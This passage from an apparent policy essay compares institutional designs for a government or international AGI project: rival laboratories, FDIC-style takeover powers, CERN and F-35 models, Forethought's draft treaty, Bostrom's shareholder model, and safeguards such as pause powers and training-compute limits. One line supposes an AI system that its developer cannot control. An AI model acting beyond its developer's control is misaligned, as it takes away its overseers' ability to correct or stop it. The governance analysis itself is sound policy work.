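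The government gained a second set of ideas and reviewers from rivalry, but only because it tolerated early failure. An AGI race that ended in 2030 might leave no time to tolerate such failure.

Rival laboratories can correct each other's technical mistakes and still agree that the government should keep funding them. These two shared an interest in continued weapons work. In 1978 both directors urged President Carter not to accept a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the director of Los Alamos later claimed that they had changed his mind. In 1995 an outside panel recommended moving Livermore's weapons design work elsewhere, but President Clinton kept both laboratories in weapons work.

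### Private labs and a power held in reserve

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) shows how Congress can keep a takeover power ready for decades. Congress created the agency in 1933 to insure bank deposits, and it takes charge of insured banks when they fail. Banks fund it through fees, so it does not depend on annual appropriations. On 10 March 2023, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and handed it to the FDIC, which sold most of it just over two weeks later.

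Supervision had worked less well. The Federal Reserve, which oversaw the bank, later admitted that its staff had found serious weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

A law for AI labs could list the events that permit a government takeover, such as the theft of a model or a system that its developer cannot control. It could require a judge's approval within days and return the lab to its owners after six months unless Congress voted otherwise. Defining those events would be the hard part, because AI researchers have no test for danger comparable to the one accountants broadly agree on for bank insolvency. A vague definition would revive investors' fear of seizure.

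### A venture owned by several states

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, under a treaty that took effect in September 1954. Members pay according to their national income, and no single parliament can close the laboratory. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. In December 1994, fourteen months after the US Congress closed the Superconducting Super Collider, the members approved the Large Hadron Collider. Under pressure from Germany, they cut their contributions in 1996, and CERN borrowed money to keep building. The collider started up in 2008.

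A treaty would protect an American-led project less, because Congress would still have to appropriate the US share. The agreement to build ITER, an international fusion reactor in France, took effect in October 2007. Two months later Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million requested for that year's US contribution.

CERN also publishes its results and does no military work, so it is weak evidence that allies could build AGI together in secret. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a template. The United States leads that programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies share the cost in return for work and access. In the AI version, the United States would make the main decisions and consult its partners, who could object or withdraw. The partners would order the next generation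 of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot, and buy a bigger cluster only if the pilot succeeded. Other Western frontier projects could join later.

Belfield ranks this partnership against private companies and a national project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. A national project comes first only on security. The rankings are based on argument rather than measurement. Belfield also assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models, and accepts that the plan would be much less attractive otherwise. If AGI is late because that trend fails, an alliance organized around one giant cluster would have put its pooled money into the wrong approach.

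Partners might accept American control more readily if it had an end date. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies set up a global satellite network in 1964. The interim terms gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at first and were to be renegotiated. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and ended the management role of the American company COMSAT by 1979. A dominant country can therefore give up power on a timetable, although voting rights over telephone traffic mattered far less to American security than control of AGI would.

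Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and eight other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought thinks allies would get most of the benefits from having a say in only a few major decisions, such as when to release a model.

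Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. The proposal's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the United States could end up able to make every major decision alone. Companies may buy up to 23 per cent of the shares without getting votes. If they bought all 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent.

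The interim terms would end five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If AGI arrived in 2030, the members would have up to five years of experience with it before settling permanent terms. If it arrived in January 2045, they would have to do so within the year, just when the country with the most control had the strongest reason to keep that control. Regular renegotiation before then would be safer for the smaller members.

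### A company with shareholders everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes joint ownership without a treaty. One or more listed companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares. In one example, no country could own more than about 20 per cent. Private money would replace most public funding. The host government could still stop training until a company met safety standards, but it would promise not to seize the company.

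Investors would need reasons to believe that promise, so the company could keep data centres and copies of its models abroad. A group of countries could also hold digital keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries continued to approve.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a US national project and compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all of them and nobody else would score 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. World share ownership is slightly more equal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But the comparison treats votes and shares as interchangeable, even though a poor American has a vote in a national project and a person with no savings has no direct say in the company.

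COMSAT was an early company of this kind. Under a 1962 law, telephone and other communications companies owned half of it and the public owned the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Its share offering raised $200 million and was oversubscribed. But its first satellite was in orbit by 1965, so its success doesn't show that shareholders would wait eighteen years. Bostrom thinks the model has the greatest advantage if AGI is near, because company law already exists and treaties take years to negotiate. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, that advantage would be smaller because there would be time to negotiate the treaty.

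### Safeguards after several changes of government

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a government project, most based on existing institutions. The last column is a judgement about how each would fare.

| Safeguard | Model | After several changes of government |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid reports of dangerous abilities, and protected dissent | CRITIC, a US alert system for urgent threats, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent panels | Alerts probably last. Dissent depends on how managers treat the first people who use it |
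| Power for any technical employee to pause training | The cord that lets Toyota workers stop a production line | Lasts as a habit while experienced staff remain, but a new director could rewrite the rule |
| A board that approves large training runs | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Weak, because a president can probably dismiss its members |
| Specialist auditors, and a separate team to estimate risk | Special inspectors general | The duty to report to Congress may outlast the auditors' independence |
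| A separate office to track rivals and plan for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment | Easy to close |
| Research on verifying treaties | Sandia National Laboratories | Strong, because finished tools remain usable |
| Limits on AI systems that do AI research | Company safety policies | Weak, because a new board could lift them |

Presidents have more reason to keep safeguards that inform them than safeguards that restrain them. CRITIC, a system for sending urgent warnings to the White House, dates from 1959 and still exists. In its first year it cut the time a warning took to arrive from nine and a half hours to less than one. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, have been less secure. Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in one night in January 2025, and a judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. In March 2025 the defence secretary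 ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, which had studied long-term military rivalry under every president from Nixon to Biden.

No more than three of the five members of the nuclear safety board may belong to one party. If an AGI board had the same rule and needed four votes to approve a training run, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree. A president could still dismiss reluctant members and nominate more willing ones, but finding them would take time and the Senate would have to confirm them.

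Verification research is best suited to a long wait. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested monitoring equipment for a nuclear treaty their governments had signed in 1974. Hastings-Woodhouse would place similar research for AI in a national laboratory outside the secret project, where foreign researchers could take part. One aim would be to build controls into the chips. Those controls would remain if the research program closed, though each new generation of chips would need them again.

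Fixed limits on training computation become less effective as training methods improve. Forethought's draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, developers in 2045 could match a 2027 run of that size with about 4 × 10²¹ operations, far below the limit. The treaty lets the organization change the limit, which solves this problem but also lets a captured board raise it.

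### Expiry dates, release dates and separate regulators

An expiry date is meant to make a later Congress decide whether it still wants a power, but Congress can renew powers out of habit. The Patriot Act of 2001 set an expiry date for sixteen surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Congress can also ignore the date, as it did in 2024 when it appropriated about half a trillion dollars for programmes whose authorizations had lapsed. An AGI project's expiry date would be harder to evade if the project also lost its permission to train models that day.

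Presidents can postpone scheduled declassification. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the automatic release of most classified records after 25 years, beginning in 2000. He and President Bush postponed the first deadline to the end of 2006. Agencies could also exempt records on subjects such as weapons and intelligence sources. Congress could set the schedule for an AGI project by law so that a president could not delay it alone, but officials would still decide which documents qualified for exemptions.

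The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. A president can bring the two together again without merging offices. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. A president could give an AI regulator a similar order to help the US beat China.

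### How the designs compare

In both tables, E marks an entry based on studies or comparable programmes, and J marks a judgement. None of the evidence comes from an AGI project.

**Arrival in 2030**

| Design | Budget | Private research | Secrecy | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash project | Few budgets to survive (E) | Labs quickly lose staff and chips (E) | A small secret can last long enough to help (E) | Suppliers have little time to entrench themselves (J) |
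| Standing programme | Easy to fund, but probably too small to matter (J) | Little effect (J) | Little to hide (J) | Low risk (J) |
| Rival public laboratories | Expensive, and slow to set up (J) | Two public employers compete for the same staff (J) | More sites to guard (J) | Little time for rivalry to help (J) |
| Private labs under a statute | Investors already pay (E) | Continues (J) | Spies can probably get in (E) | The labs help to write the rules (E) |
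| Jointly owned venture | A treaty may come too late (J) | Suffers if members ban outside training (J) | More countries can leak (J) | The host country dominates (J) |

**Arrival in 2045**

| Design | Budget | Private research | Secrecy | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash project | Cuts are likely before it succeeds (E) | Bans and fear of seizure do lasting harm (J) | Outsiders rediscover most methods (E) | One method and its suppliers become entrenched (E) |
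| Standing programme | Small sums usually survive, but expansion is uncertain (E) | Grants may attract private work (E) | Outsiders can check most results (J) | Staff want to announce that the signs have appeared (J) |
| Rival public laboratories | Established laboratories are hard to close (E) | Depends on how much they share with companies (E) | Rivals can check each other in secret (E) | More methods survive, but the laboratories defend common interests (E) |
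| Private labs under a statute | Investors may leave (J) | Suffers least if the takeover power is narrow (J) | Trade secrets spread as staff move (J) | The regulator may come to favour the labs (E) |
| Jointly owned venture | Partners steady it, but Congress can still withhold its share (E) | A long ban on outside training does serious harm (J) | Spies have more countries and more years to work with (J) | Harder for one faction to control (J) |

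The entries for the crash project differ most between the tables because its main advantage is speed. Rival laboratories become more useful with time, but their most reliable strength in 2045 is that they are hard to close, which is also one of their faults.

### Hard to cancel and hard to stop

Contracts in forty states, a treaty and a fund outside the annual budget would all help a project last until 2045, whether the project is good or bad.

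Suppose half of all projects have chosen a method that will work. Congress cancels 5 per cent of the good projects each year and 15 per cent of the bad ones, because some of the bad projects' failures are visible. A protective law then halves both cancellation rates.

| Over eighteen years | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects that survive | 40% | 63% |
| Bad projects that survive | 5% | 25% |
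| Share of the survivors that are bad | 12% | 28% |
| Average years of funding for a bad project | 6.3 | 10.1 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the size of the project matters. The extra years of funding for each bad project would cost about $460 billion at the Manhattan Project's rate of $122 billion a year, compared with about $7.5 billion at $2 billion a year. Congress can much more easily afford to protect a small programme that might prove to be a mistake than a crash project.

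A law could also protect researchers for longer than their methods, for example by guaranteeing the pay of a core research staff for ten years but ending each contract for a particular method after four unless outside reviewers supported its renewal. Any review date involves a guess about how long a good idea needs, and a strict review in Livermore's second year would probably have closed the laboratory.

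A design can make it easy to stop a dangerous training run but hard to close the institution running it. Bostrom's company would keep its owners even if the government halted its work. The foreign-held keys are less selective, because countries that could shut down the data centres to prevent a seizure could also do so during an unrelated trade dispute.

Governments that are deliberately holding AGI back need inspectors who are very hard to dismiss, because one year without inspections could let a hidden programme get permanently ahead. Keeping a mediocre inspectorate too long would do less damage than losing a good one. The laboratories that would eventually build AGI, by contrast, should have to stop training whenever their permission lapses.
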